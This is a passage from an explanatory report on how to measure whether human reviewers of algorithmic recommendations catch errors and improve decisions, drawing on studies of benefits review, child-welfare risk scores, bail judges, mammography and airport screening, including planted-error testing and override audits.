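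Suppose an official and the software disagree about 100 claims, and the software is right about 60. Always following the software would get 60 right. An ideal decision-maker would follow it on 60 carefully chosen claims and get 90 of the 100 right. The official follows it on 70 claims and gets 66 of the 100 right, while an ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it 70 times would get 86 right.

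Combining the official's judgement with the software's could therefore have produced 30 more correct decisions than the software alone, and the official achieved 6 of these. Of the rest, 4 (13 percent of the 30) were lost because the official followed the software too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 20 (67 percent) were lost because the official followed it on the wrong claims, which is called discrimination loss. This official needs help recognising which recommendations are wrong, and telling them to trust the software less would do little good.

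Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on law school admission questions. Participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their payoff very little. Most of their loss came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Because the framework measures losses in payoff, it can also handle errors that do unequal harm. Its weakness is that researchers have to estimate the ideal decision-maker's results, which are easy to overestimate when every file is different.

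Both methods require reviewers to make a first decision without advice. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may anchor on their first answer. An agency could collect first decisions on a random sample of claims, but reviewers might work differently on those claims than on the rest. Researchers also haven't settled on a single measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, identifies three main views of appropriate reliance and finds little research on whether they are valid across different kinds of work.

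### What studies of real and simulated errors have found

Some of the best evidence that overseers can detect errors comes from a software fault. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that gives calls about possible child abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20, and call workers decide which ones to investigate. After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a glitch miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and analysed 11,802 referrals.

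Among cases with a displayed score from 11 to 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30 percent of the others, so they noticed risk that the score had missed. They also resisted some scores that were too high. The tool marked the cases it rated highest-risk for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline one. They investigated 66 percent of all the cases it marked, but only 57 percent of those it should not have marked.

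These results are encouraging, but the ground truth was only a corrected risk score, which could itself be wrong about a child. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, among investigated cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This supports the workers' judgement, although it covers only the families they chose to investigate.

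The workers had two advantages that other overseers may lack. They could look up the county's records themselves, including information that the glitch had removed from the score, and they had made these decisions before without the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

In the 2023 mammography study in *Radiology*, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate even though they could see the original images. The EDPS suggests showing how confident the system is in each prediction. This would improve sensitivity only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

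Explanations don't seem to help reliably either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations did raise the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but there was no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. People can raise that rate just by following more advice when most of it is right.

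### Where the right answers come from

All of these measures depend on ground truth. Experts can establish it by re-examining cases without seeing the software's output or the reviewer's decision. It can also come from later facts, such as a tax return that shows what a claimant earned.

Experts who can see the recommendation may be drawn towards it, just as the reviewer was, and count some wrong recommendations as correct. Hiding the recommendation doesn't help if everyone relies on the same bad evidence. If 200 of the agency's 500 wrong recommendations come from false wage reports and the experts read only the payslips on file, they will find 300 errors. A reviewer who corrected 200 of those would appear to detect 67 percent of errors, when the true figure is 40 percent.

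Random mistakes by the experts make a good reviewer look worse. Suppose the system makes 500 wrong recommendations on 10,000 claims, and the experts re-examine every claim and misjudge 2 percent of them. They will label 190 correct recommendations as wrong and 10 wrong ones as correct, so they will count 680 errors, of which 490 are real. A perfect reviewer, who overrode all 500 wrong recommendations and nothing else, would appear to have caught only 72 percent of the errors. If the system were wrong on 1 percent of claims instead of 5 percent, a perfect reviewer would appear to have caught only 33 percent.

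The experts therefore have to be very accurate when the software is very accurate. The agency can have two of them judge each claim independently and a third settle any disagreement. If the first two often disagree, the agency should be cautious about any detection rate based on their answers.

Checking recommendations against later facts avoids some of these mistakes but may reveal errors that nobody could have caught at the time. If a later tax return shows that a recommendation was wrong, and nothing in the file suggested it, the agency should count this as an error that reached a claimant but not as evidence that the reviewer was careless. Investigators can record separately whether each recommendation was wrong and whether the file contained any sign of it.

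Predictions are harder to mark as right or wrong. If software estimates a family's risk of harm at 10 percent and harm occurs, the estimate may still have been reasonable. Investigators can check whether harm occurs in about 10 percent of cases with that estimate, but they can't determine from this which estimates the reviewer should have overridden. Langer and colleagues note that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before outputs can be marked as unfair.

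Establishing which outputs were wrong also takes a lot of work. Investigators can find out whether overrides reduce the number of errors by reopening only the overrides, but to estimate the detection rate they also have to look for errors among the approvals. If they reopen all 400 of the benefits reviewer's overrides and 1,000 of the 9,600 approvals, they can expect to find about 31 missed errors. That suggests about 300 in total, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 200 to 400, which puts the detection rate between 33 and 50 percent. A more precise estimate would require reopening thousands more claims, or planting errors in claims whose right answers the agency already knows.

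## Can planted errors test an overseer at work?

A planted error is a deliberately wrong output that an evaluator shows an overseer to see whether they catch it. Data protection authorities suggest such tests, which they call "secret shopping", in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) also includes them.

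*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test of this kind in breast cancer screening at a large American hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Half showed a cancer, and the other half came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers.

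### From hospital to benefits office

A benefits agency could follow much the same procedure. It first has to choose errors that fit the goal it has given its reviewers. If it wants fewer wrongful refusals, most of the planted errors should refuse people who are eligible. Investigators can copy mistakes the software has made before, such as counting a payslip twice, and plant each kind roughly in proportion to how often the software makes it. They should include difficult errors, as Evans and colleagues did with tumours, because every reviewer would score well on a set of obvious ones.

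Investigators can then build the false outputs by taking a closed claim whose right answer they have established, changing the name and claim number, and replacing the recommendation with a wrong one. Everything else the reviewer might check has to fit, including the software's explanation and the claimant's entry in other databases. In the hospital study, each planted patient had a fictitious name, date of birth and identification number, and a suitable medical history.

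The planted claims then enter the reviewer's normal queue, a few at a time. The agency can tell reviewers that it runs such tests without telling them when, or which claims are false. All 14 radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case.

Before planting any claims, the agency has to make sure none can lead to a real letter or payment. The software should intercept the decision on a planted claim as soon as the reviewer enters it, and keep it out of official statistics and any data the developer uses to retrain the system. Evans and colleagues blocked their planted cases from the hospital's official reports. A radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report learned then that the case was a test.

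The agency counts an override of a planted error as a catch and an approval as a miss. It should separately record whether the reviewer entered the right decision, since a reviewer can notice that a payment is wrong and replace it with another wrong amount.

The agency also has to plant some correct recommendations as controls, so that nobody can get a perfect score by overriding everything. If reviewers override 15 percent of these controls but only 2 percent of the correct recommendations on real claims, they can probably tell which files are planted. A few dozen controls are too few to measure the false override rate, because at 2 percent a reviewer would override only one or two of them. The agency can measure that rate better by reopening real claims where reviewers overrode the recommendation.

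### Artificial guns and undercover testers

Airports have used planted errors for years, because a security screener might work for a very long time without seeing a real bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's luggage. The software records whether the screener reports the threat, and tells them that it was artificial.

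According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), many airports use results from threat image projection to enforce an EU rule. Under the rule, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88 percent of the artificial threats.

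Undercover tests in the United States have produced far worse results. ABC News reported in 2015 that airport staff had failed 67 of 70 tests in which government testers posed as passengers. In one test, an alarm went off, but staff patted the tester down and missed a fake explosive taped to his back. For *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) asked a source whether the failure rate in a later round was 80 percent, and the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." Both figures come from unnamed people because the results are classified. In DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), government inspectors confirmed weaknesses in screeners' performance and equipment but published no failure rate.

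These results are compatible with the 88 percent because threat image projection tests only whether a screener notices a threat on a screen. An undercover tester faces the whole checkpoint, including metal detectors and pat-downs, and actively tries to beat it. Similarly, a planted recommendation can show whether a benefits reviewer notices errors, but not whether their corrections reach claimants. To test that, an investigator would have to pose as a claimant and follow the application through to payment, which takes much longer than planting errors and produces far fewer cases.

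Test results can also depend on who runs the test. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), an audit for the US Congress, covered two offices that ran undercover tests for the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for airport screening. One office relied partly on airport staff to run its tests. The auditors compared their results with those headquarters staff got from the same tests, and concluded that the office could not ensure the quality of its results. In 2016, they had also found the detection rates from an earlier testing programme unreliable. A benefits agency should therefore be wary of letting a team's own manager plant the errors, since a high score makes the manager look good.

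### People miss more errors when errors are rare

Nine months after the last planted mammogram, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 again in a single laboratory session of about three hours. They knew they were in a study, and half of the images showed cancer. They missed 12 percent of the cancers, compared with 30 percent in ordinary work. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the hospital's radiologists had missed the first time.

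This is an example of the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported the original experiment, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did. In a 2007 replication with X-ray images of luggage, people missed 20 percent of targets when 50 percent of bags contained one and 46 percent when 2 percent did. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the effect in screeners who had just been trained, so training doesn't remove it.

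Detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often targets appear overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of people who searched for illegal items in a game. They found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A benefits reviewer might therefore find common errors well but miss most errors of a kind that occurs once in a thousand claims.

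*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not change consistently. Small studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

If planting makes errors seem common, reviewers will probably lower their threshold for overriding. The reviewer who detects 40 percent of errors, for example, wrongly overrides 2.1 percent of correct recommendations. If their sensitivity (*d′*) stayed the same but their threshold fell until they overrode 10 percent of correct recommendations, they would detect about 69 percent of errors. A manager who looked only at the planted errors would see this improvement but miss the additional wrong overrides. If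 the reviewer treated all 10,000 real claims this way, the agency would end up with about 1,105 errors instead of 500.

It is less clear how far the prevalence effect applies to benefit claims, because most of the evidence comes from people searching images. Caruso and colleagues found that the effect is larger when people learn after every trial whether they were right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted things into categories without feedback, and began to include more things in a category as real examples became rarer. An official who seldom learns whether a decision was correct might therefore show a weaker prevalence effect, or the opposite effect.

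The safest approach is to plant errors slowly. If the software is wrong on 1 percent of claims and the agency plants 62 errors among 1,000 real claims, more than 6 percent of the recommendations the reviewer sees are wrong. Planting 5 errors per 1,000 real claims raises the share only to about 1.5 percent, but planting all 62 then takes 12,400 real claims, or about three months of one reviewer's work at 200 claims a day. In the hospital study, the planted cases raised the share of mammograms showing cancer from about 0.3 to 1 percent, which Evans and colleagues thought too small a change to affect the results.

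A burst of frequent errors can also distort later results. In the 2013 experiment, screeners looked at five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. They found threats more reliably in that set and in the fifth, when threats were rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. An agency that tests its reviewers just after an intensive training session may therefore overestimate how well they usually do.

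### Testing as a way to improve detection

Planted errors can help people detect real ones, which biases them as a measure but can also make them useful. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. Adding extra trials that always contained a target raised the students' detection of the other, real targets from 68.7 to 74.4 percent, without a noticeable increase in false alarms. The extra trials helped whether or not the students were told how they had done on them, although feedback improved their accuracy overall.

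These extra trials made up a quarter of what the students saw in that part of the experiment. No benefits agency would plant errors that often, and the improvement might be much smaller at a realistic rate. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which a different method, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, was the only one that improved detection of rare targets, but it also produced more false alarms.

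An agency that wants fewer missed errors should also consider paying for a second reviewer. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not achieve higher sensitivity than having two people screen. But the cost of double review grows with the number of claims, and Becker and colleagues note that the evidence is mixed on whether it reduces the prevalence effect.

If the agency is testing mainly to measure its reviewers' usual performance, it should hold back the results until the end of the test period. If it mainly wants them to improve, it should tell them about each miss immediately, while they still remember the file.

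### How many errors are enough?

To estimate the detection rate *H* to within a margin *E*, the agency needs approximately *n* errors, where

*n* = 1.96² × *H*(1 − *H*) / *E*²

The 1.96 means the estimate should fall within the margin about 95 percent of the time. For a detection rate of 80 percent and a margin of 10 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.01, or about 62 errors.

To find 62 natural errors, investigators can expect to re-examine 1,240 claims if the system's error rate is 5 percent, and 6,200 if it is 1 percent.

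| Expected detection rate | Margin | Errors needed | Claims to re-examine at a 5 percent system error rate | Claims to re-examine at 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 10 points | 62 | 1,240 | 6,200 |
| 50 percent | 10 points | 97 | 1,940 | 9,700 |
| 80 percent | 5 points | 246 | 4,920 | 24,600 |

If a full investigation takes an hour, finding 62 natural errors takes about 1,240 hours at the higher error rate and 6,200 hours at the lower one. If a realistic planted file takes three hours to build, 62 errors and 62 controls take 372 hours whatever the error rate. Planting therefore saves the most time when the software is very accurate. Planting doesn't measure the software's accuracy, so the agency still needs a separate estimate of the system error rate to check whether a reviewer breaks even.

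Sixty-two errors are enough for one overall figure. If the agency divides them equally among four kinds of error, it has about 15 of each, and the margin of error for each kind grows to about 20 percentage points. If it spreads them over ten reviewers, it can judge the team but not individual reviewers. Each radiologist in the hospital study saw only about eight planted cases, cancers and controls together, so Evans and colleagues treated the whole practice as a single observer. Even then, their overall figure was 30 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 43 percent.

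The agency could score ten reviewers separately by showing them all the same 62 errors. This adds little to the cost of building the files, but reviewers who talk to each other may recognise the errors.

### Fakes that staff recognise, and errors nobody planted

Some of the artificial threat images shown to airport screeners are easy to recognise as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images, and estimated that 34 percent had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation. In some, the threat appeared to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others had no technical flaws but were unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65 percent of the images with loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those with a bag or suitcase.

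Screeners could also learn to recognise particular threats. At the airport in the study, the software had used each stored threat an average of about 376 times in a year. In a benefits office, a claim number out of sequence or a claimant with no earlier correspondence might give away a planted error. Reviewers who notice such things may score well on planted errors but poorly on real ones, and may even start looking for signs of a test instead of mistakes.

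Before the test begins, the agency can ask a few experienced reviewers to try to tell planted files from real ones. If they do better than chance, investigators should find out what gave the planted files away and rebuild them. The agency then has to exclude those reviewers from the test and keep making new files as old ones become familiar.

Planted errors may not represent all the mistakes the software makes, even if reviewers can't tell them from real ones. Of the software's 500 mistakes, 200 come from false wage reports. Planting errors of this kind would be pointless, because a reviewer couldn't detect them from the file. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the planted errors might catch 240 of the other 300 mistakes, but that is only 48 percent of all 500.

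Investigators also can't plant errors they haven't thought of. This is a serious problem if reviewers learn from the test. In one of the experiments by Becker and colleagues, students searched for two letters, but the extra trials contained only one of them. They became better at finding that letter but not the other. If an agency plants mostly double-counted payslips, its reviewers may learn to check payslips and still overlook missing rent.

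The agency can find out how misleading the planted errors are by comparing them with natural ones. Suppose that reviewers catch 50 of 62 planted errors, or 81 percent. Investigators then reopen 1,000 random claims and find 50 natural errors, of which reviewers had caught 30, or 60 percent. Chance would rarely produce a gap this large, so the agency should report the lower figure. This check uses up much of the money that planting was supposed to save, but the agency needn't repeat it every month. Between checks, it can use planted errors to see whether reviewers' performance is rising or falling, as long as the errors stay equally hard to catch.

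### Testing without harming staff or claimants

Reviewers may reasonably resent a secret test that can get them fired, especially if the result depends heavily on luck. Suppose the agency plants 10 errors a month for each reviewer and requires at least 70 percent detection. A reviewer whose true detection rate is 80 percent has about a 12 percent chance of failing in any month, and about a 79 percent chance of failing at least once in a year. If the agency instead waits until it has 62 results, this reviewer's chance of failing is about 3 percent, but the agency will take longer to notice a careless reviewer.

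The Global Privacy Assembly's resolution advises organisations to judge overseers on their diligence, not on the outcome of a decision. That is a good reason to look at how a reviewer handled the case before blaming them for a missed error, since they may have read the whole file and been unlucky. Telling staff about the programme in advance and using the first results only for training should also help. Tests aren't always unpopular. Becker and colleagues cite research in which baggage screeners said that threat image projection made their work more engaging.

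Claimants can be harmed too, for instance if a planted refusal gets past the software's block and reaches a real person. Using fictitious claimants reduces this risk, but it requires building complete files instead of altering the recommendations on live claims. Planted files also take up reviewers' time while real claimants wait. A reviewer who handles 200 claims a day would spend about five hours on 124 planted files. That delay is minor in a benefits office but could be serious in an emergency department.

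Staff who are used to tests may also mistake a real emergency for one. A simulator is safer where an override would shut down a whole system or send out an ambulance, but people know they are in a simulator and may behave differently.

The agency also has to be willing to act on what it learns. One TSA office in the GAO audit had submitted nine security weaknesses for correction since 2015, all discovered through undercover tests. By September 2018, the TSA's process for dealing with such weaknesses had not formally resolved any of them.

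## Are decisions better with the overseer than without?

A reviewer who catches most planted errors can still make real decisions worse by overriding too many correct recommendations. To find out whether the reviewer helps, the agency needs to know the value added, which is the expected loss when the system decides alone minus the expected loss when the overseer takes part:

*V* = E[*L*<sub>system alone</sub>] − E[*L*<sub>system with overseer</sub>]

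Here *L* is the harm a decision does, and E is the average over all cases the system might face. If every error does one unit of harm, the expected loss is the error rate. If *V* is negative, the agency would do better to follow the software every time.

Many studies instead compare people working alone with people using software. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that this is the relevant comparison in medicine, where AI supports doctors and regulations require human oversight. It is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, but it can't show whether a doctor using the software makes better decisions than the software alone.

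*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

The table shows three tasks on which researchers measured how well the person performed alone, the system alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes the first two. The third comes from *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomised trial that scored doctors' reports on electrical tests of muscles and nerves.

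| Task | Person alone | System alone | Person with system | Gain over person alone | Value added by the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct | 14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct | 9 points | 17 points |
| Writing EMG reports | score of 0.94 | score of 0.70 | score of 0.94 | none | 0.24 |

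The software helped people most with the hotel reviews, but that was also the only one of the three tasks on which the software alone would have done better than people using it. It didn't help the doctors at all, but the reports would have been much worse without the doctors.

### Auditing the overrides is enough

When a reviewer accepts a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong, the claimant gets the decision the software would have made anyway. The reviewer therefore adds value only by overriding recommendations.

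Suppose that a reviewer handles *n* claims and overrides *m* of them. The gain from an override is the loss the software's recommendation would have caused minus the loss the reviewer's decision causes. The gain on every accepted claim is zero, so the average over all *n* claims is

*V* = (total gain from the *m* overrides) / *n* = (*m*/*n*) × *G*

where *G* is the average gain per override. In words, value added equals the override rate times the average gain per override.

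The benefits reviewer overrides 400 of 10,000 recommendations, or 4 percent. Half of the overrides remove an error and half introduce one, so *G* and *V* are both zero. If a colleague also overrode 400 recommendations but got 250 of them right, *G* would be (250 − 150)/400, or 0.25. There would be 100 fewer errors in 10,000 claims, so *V* would be 0.01.

Investigators can therefore estimate *V* from the overridden claims alone. Checking the accepted claims for missed errors would help the agency improve the review, but investigators don't need to do this to decide whether the review is better than no review.

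To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the colleague's improvement with statistical significance by comparing error rates, investigators would have to reopen about 6,700 reviewed claims and 6,700 unreviewed ones. Auditing the overrides requires reopening only 400, and a split of 250 correct to 150 incorrect is very unlikely to be due to chance. A much smaller audit can be too imprecise to be useful. If investigators reopened a random 100 of the first reviewer's overrides and found half of them correct, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 68 fewer errors to 68 more.

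The same formula works when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose all 400 of the first reviewer's overrides turned refusals into payments, and the agency considers a wrongful refusal three times as harmful as a wrongful payment. Each correct override then gains 3 units and each incorrect one loses 1, so *G* is 1 and *V* is 0.04. The reviewer has reduced the total harm without changing the number of errors.

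Somebody other than the reviewer should judge whether the review improved the decision. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), 20 doctors reviewed medical consultations without knowing whether an AI system or a clinician had conducted them, and rated the clinical significance of their own edits. Such ratings may show a designer which edits matter to doctors, but people who have just changed something presumably think they improved it.

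In a hiring experiment, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) compared participants' results with what they would have achieved if they had always followed the algorithm's recommendations, which isolates the effect of their deviations. Participants frequently overrode the recommendations on engineering candidates, and were right to do so.

### When the software would behave differently alone

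An audit of overrides depends on two assumptions, either of which can be false. The first is that the software would have made the same recommendations without a reviewer. The second is that an accepted recommendation has the same effect whether or not a person approved it.

At Zalando, an online fashion retailer, algorithms set prices and managers can override them with bigger discounts. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) blocked these overrides in an experiment reported in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*. The affected products became more expensive, as expected, but the average price across the whole range fell very slightly. The researchers, three of whom worked for Zalando, believe the algorithm was balancing the overall price level. An audit of only the overridden products would have missed the effect on other prices. Benefits software with a fixed monthly budget could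 similarly refuse one claimant because a reviewer had approved another.

Developers may also design software on the assumption that somebody will check it. A fraud detector might flag 10 percent of claims because officials will clear most of them. Nobody would let that version refuse claims by itself, so comparing it with the reviewed decisions would make the officials look far more valuable than they are. The fair baseline is the software as the agency would configure it without a reviewer, and the developer can calculate what that version would decide alongside the usual recommendations. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) addresses the related problem of designing recommendations for people who follow them only some of the time.

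Some benefits of review take time to appear. If the developer retrains the software on the reviewer's corrections, past overrides are partly why today's recommendations are good, but the audit does not measure that benefit. Staff may also enter incomes more carefully if they know that someone will read the file.

The second assumption failed at a large German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), customers received investment advice either from an AI system or from bankers who had seen the system's advice and had the final say. The bankers changed the type of advice without reducing its average quality. But customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially on riskier investments, and made more money as a result.

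An audit of the bankers' overrides would have put their value at about zero. Customers seem to have responded out of emotional trust, since Yang and colleagues found no evidence that customers expected better advice from a banker and an AI system working together. That trust could also make customers follow bad advice more closely.

### Taking the reviewer away at random

A randomised trial avoids these assumptions by showing what happens without the reviewer. In the simplest design, the agency randomly assigns each claim to be decided with or without a reviewer, and investigators compare the harm in the two groups.

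Huelden and colleagues ran two trials of roughly this kind. The first covered about 33,000 products and was limited to the overrides that a forecast rated least promising. For 15 days, the company blocked a random selection of these overrides without telling the managers. This raised prices by 30 percent and cut sales by 65 percent, but increased profit by an estimated 237 percent.

The second trial covered 650,000 products for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. Among the products that managers had tried to reprice, revenue fell by 38 percent and profit didn't change significantly overall. But blocking the half of overrides with the higher predicted quality reduced profit, so those overrides had been worth making. A benefits agency that found a similar pattern could require a second opinion only for the kinds of override that usually turn out wrong. Two weeks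 is a short time in fashion, though, and these results don't show whether Zalando later had to discount unsold stock.

Managers had overridden only about 7 percent of the prices in the second trial. Blocking these overrides had no detectable effect on revenue or profit across the whole range, because the other 93 percent of prices diluted any effect. Agencies with low override rates will have the same difficulty detecting an effect across all their decisions, which is another reason to look closely at the overrides.

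A trial can also change the review it is meant to measure. If half the claims skip review and the same staff handle the rest, they have twice as long for each claim and will probably do better than usual. The agency should keep the number of claims per reviewer the same and compare claims by the group it assigned them to, even if a reviewer barely looked at some of them. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of 101 doctors with and without AI, compared results by assigned group. It treated a comparison based on who had actually used the AI as exploratory, because use could depend on a doctor's skill or a case's difficulty.

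Researchers can randomise people instead of cases. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave half of a large group of lenders a slider that let them adjust a machine-generated credit score. This discretion improved slightly on the machine's recommendations, according to a summary in *Rise of the Machines*. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (2020), giving merchants at a car-parts retailer the power to override the company's software had a negative effect on average, according to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*.

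If the agency can't send out unreviewed decisions, it can have the software decide each claim without showing the result to the official, who decides the claim independently. Investigators then compare the two decisions. This shows how officials alone compare with software alone, but not how well officials use the software's recommendations. For that, the agency also needs the official's decision after seeing the output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording a doctor's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. It describes an experiment in which 20 people each scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8 percent accurate before they saw the AI's output and 69.2 percent accurate afterwards.

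The agency could also remove review in stages. If it has ten teams, one team could stop reviewing each month, in random order, and investigators could compare it with teams still reviewing that month. Comparing an office only with its own past is much weaker. *The value of Man in AI and Man* describes a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers made its decisions until 2020, AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and officers have since made them with AI recommendations. If results changed after mid-2023, the officers may have been the cause, but so may changes in the economy or the applicants.

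The company can still use its records to learn where people are most useful. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions relied more on soft information, knowledge that is hard to quantify. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

### Judges and a risk score in Dane County

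In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature alone or to require cash bail. Software called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses the person's age and roughly eight facts about their criminal history, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

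In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed an experiment in which the software calculated a recommendation for every case but the judge saw it in only a random half. They compared the judge alone, the judge with the recommendation, and the recommendation alone. The data covered 1,891 first arrests. The researchers left out repeat arrests because a judge's decision might reflect what the judge had seen in the person's earlier cases.

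Showing the judge the recommendation made them agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but didn't significantly change how often they were wrong. A decision counted as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new crime if released, or released someone who then committed one.

The recommendation alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, with or without the recommendation. The researchers could estimate only a range for this difference, because software never decided a case alone and nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under a different decision. They estimated that the judge alone was clearly preferable to the recommendation alone if an unnecessary cash bail does at least 1.78 times as much harm as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, neither was clearly better. A language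 model, Llama 3, was also harsher than the judge.

These results give different answers to the two questions at the start of this section. The software did little or nothing to improve the judge's decisions, but the judge reduced unnecessary bail compared with the software. A county that looked only at the first comparison might conclude that the tool was useless and miss the evidence that its human overseer was worth having. The evidence is provisional because Ben-Michael and colleagues used interim data from about 40 percent of the cases in the trial.

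Judges outside Dane County have done much worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 percent of the judges they studied underperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides that were no better than random. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence that judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release people, which increased detention. In Dane County, by contrast, the judge was usually more lenient than the software when they disagreed.

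The studies used different algorithms and methods, so their results don't contradict each other. They suggest that an average over all reviewers can be misleading. If one reviewer in ten improves the software's decisions and the other nine make them worse, an agency would do better to find that one reviewer than to keep or abolish review for everybody.

### What more than a hundred experiments found

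Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, because the experiments used different scales.

| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
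| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that involve creating content | 0.19 |
| The same, where people alone were better than AI alone | 0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone was better than people alone | −0.54 |

The result for creative tasks could be due to chance, although it differs significantly from the result for choosing between options. Most oversight, including the review of benefit claims, is closer to choosing between options.

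The average of −0.23 compares the human-AI combination with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The overseer's value added is the difference between the combination and AI alone, and that comparison would be at least as favorable to the combination. Where AI was better than people, the two comparisons are the same, and adding the human lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. In over 95 percent of the systems, the human made the final decision.

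In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same researchers reviewed experiments with generative AI and reached a similar conclusion. People with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the data may contain errors. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI working alone, so the other 91 percent can't show whether a human improved on the system.

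Results from recent medical studies vary just as much. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, an AI system identified every confirmed case of a serious heart-valve disease, while cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed 20.6 percent. The AI's help hardly changed their reporting, especially that of the most experienced. The cardiologists' involvement seems to make decisions worse here, but a system that finds every sick patient may also raise false alarms, in which case their caution could be useful.

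*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of clinical research, found that AI assistance increased detection in mammography and colonoscopy. The review covered one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which AI didn't improve doctors' performance even though the model alone scored higher. The trial didn't establish why, but the doctors might have ignored good advice or failed to ask the model the right questions.

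### May an agency withhold review?

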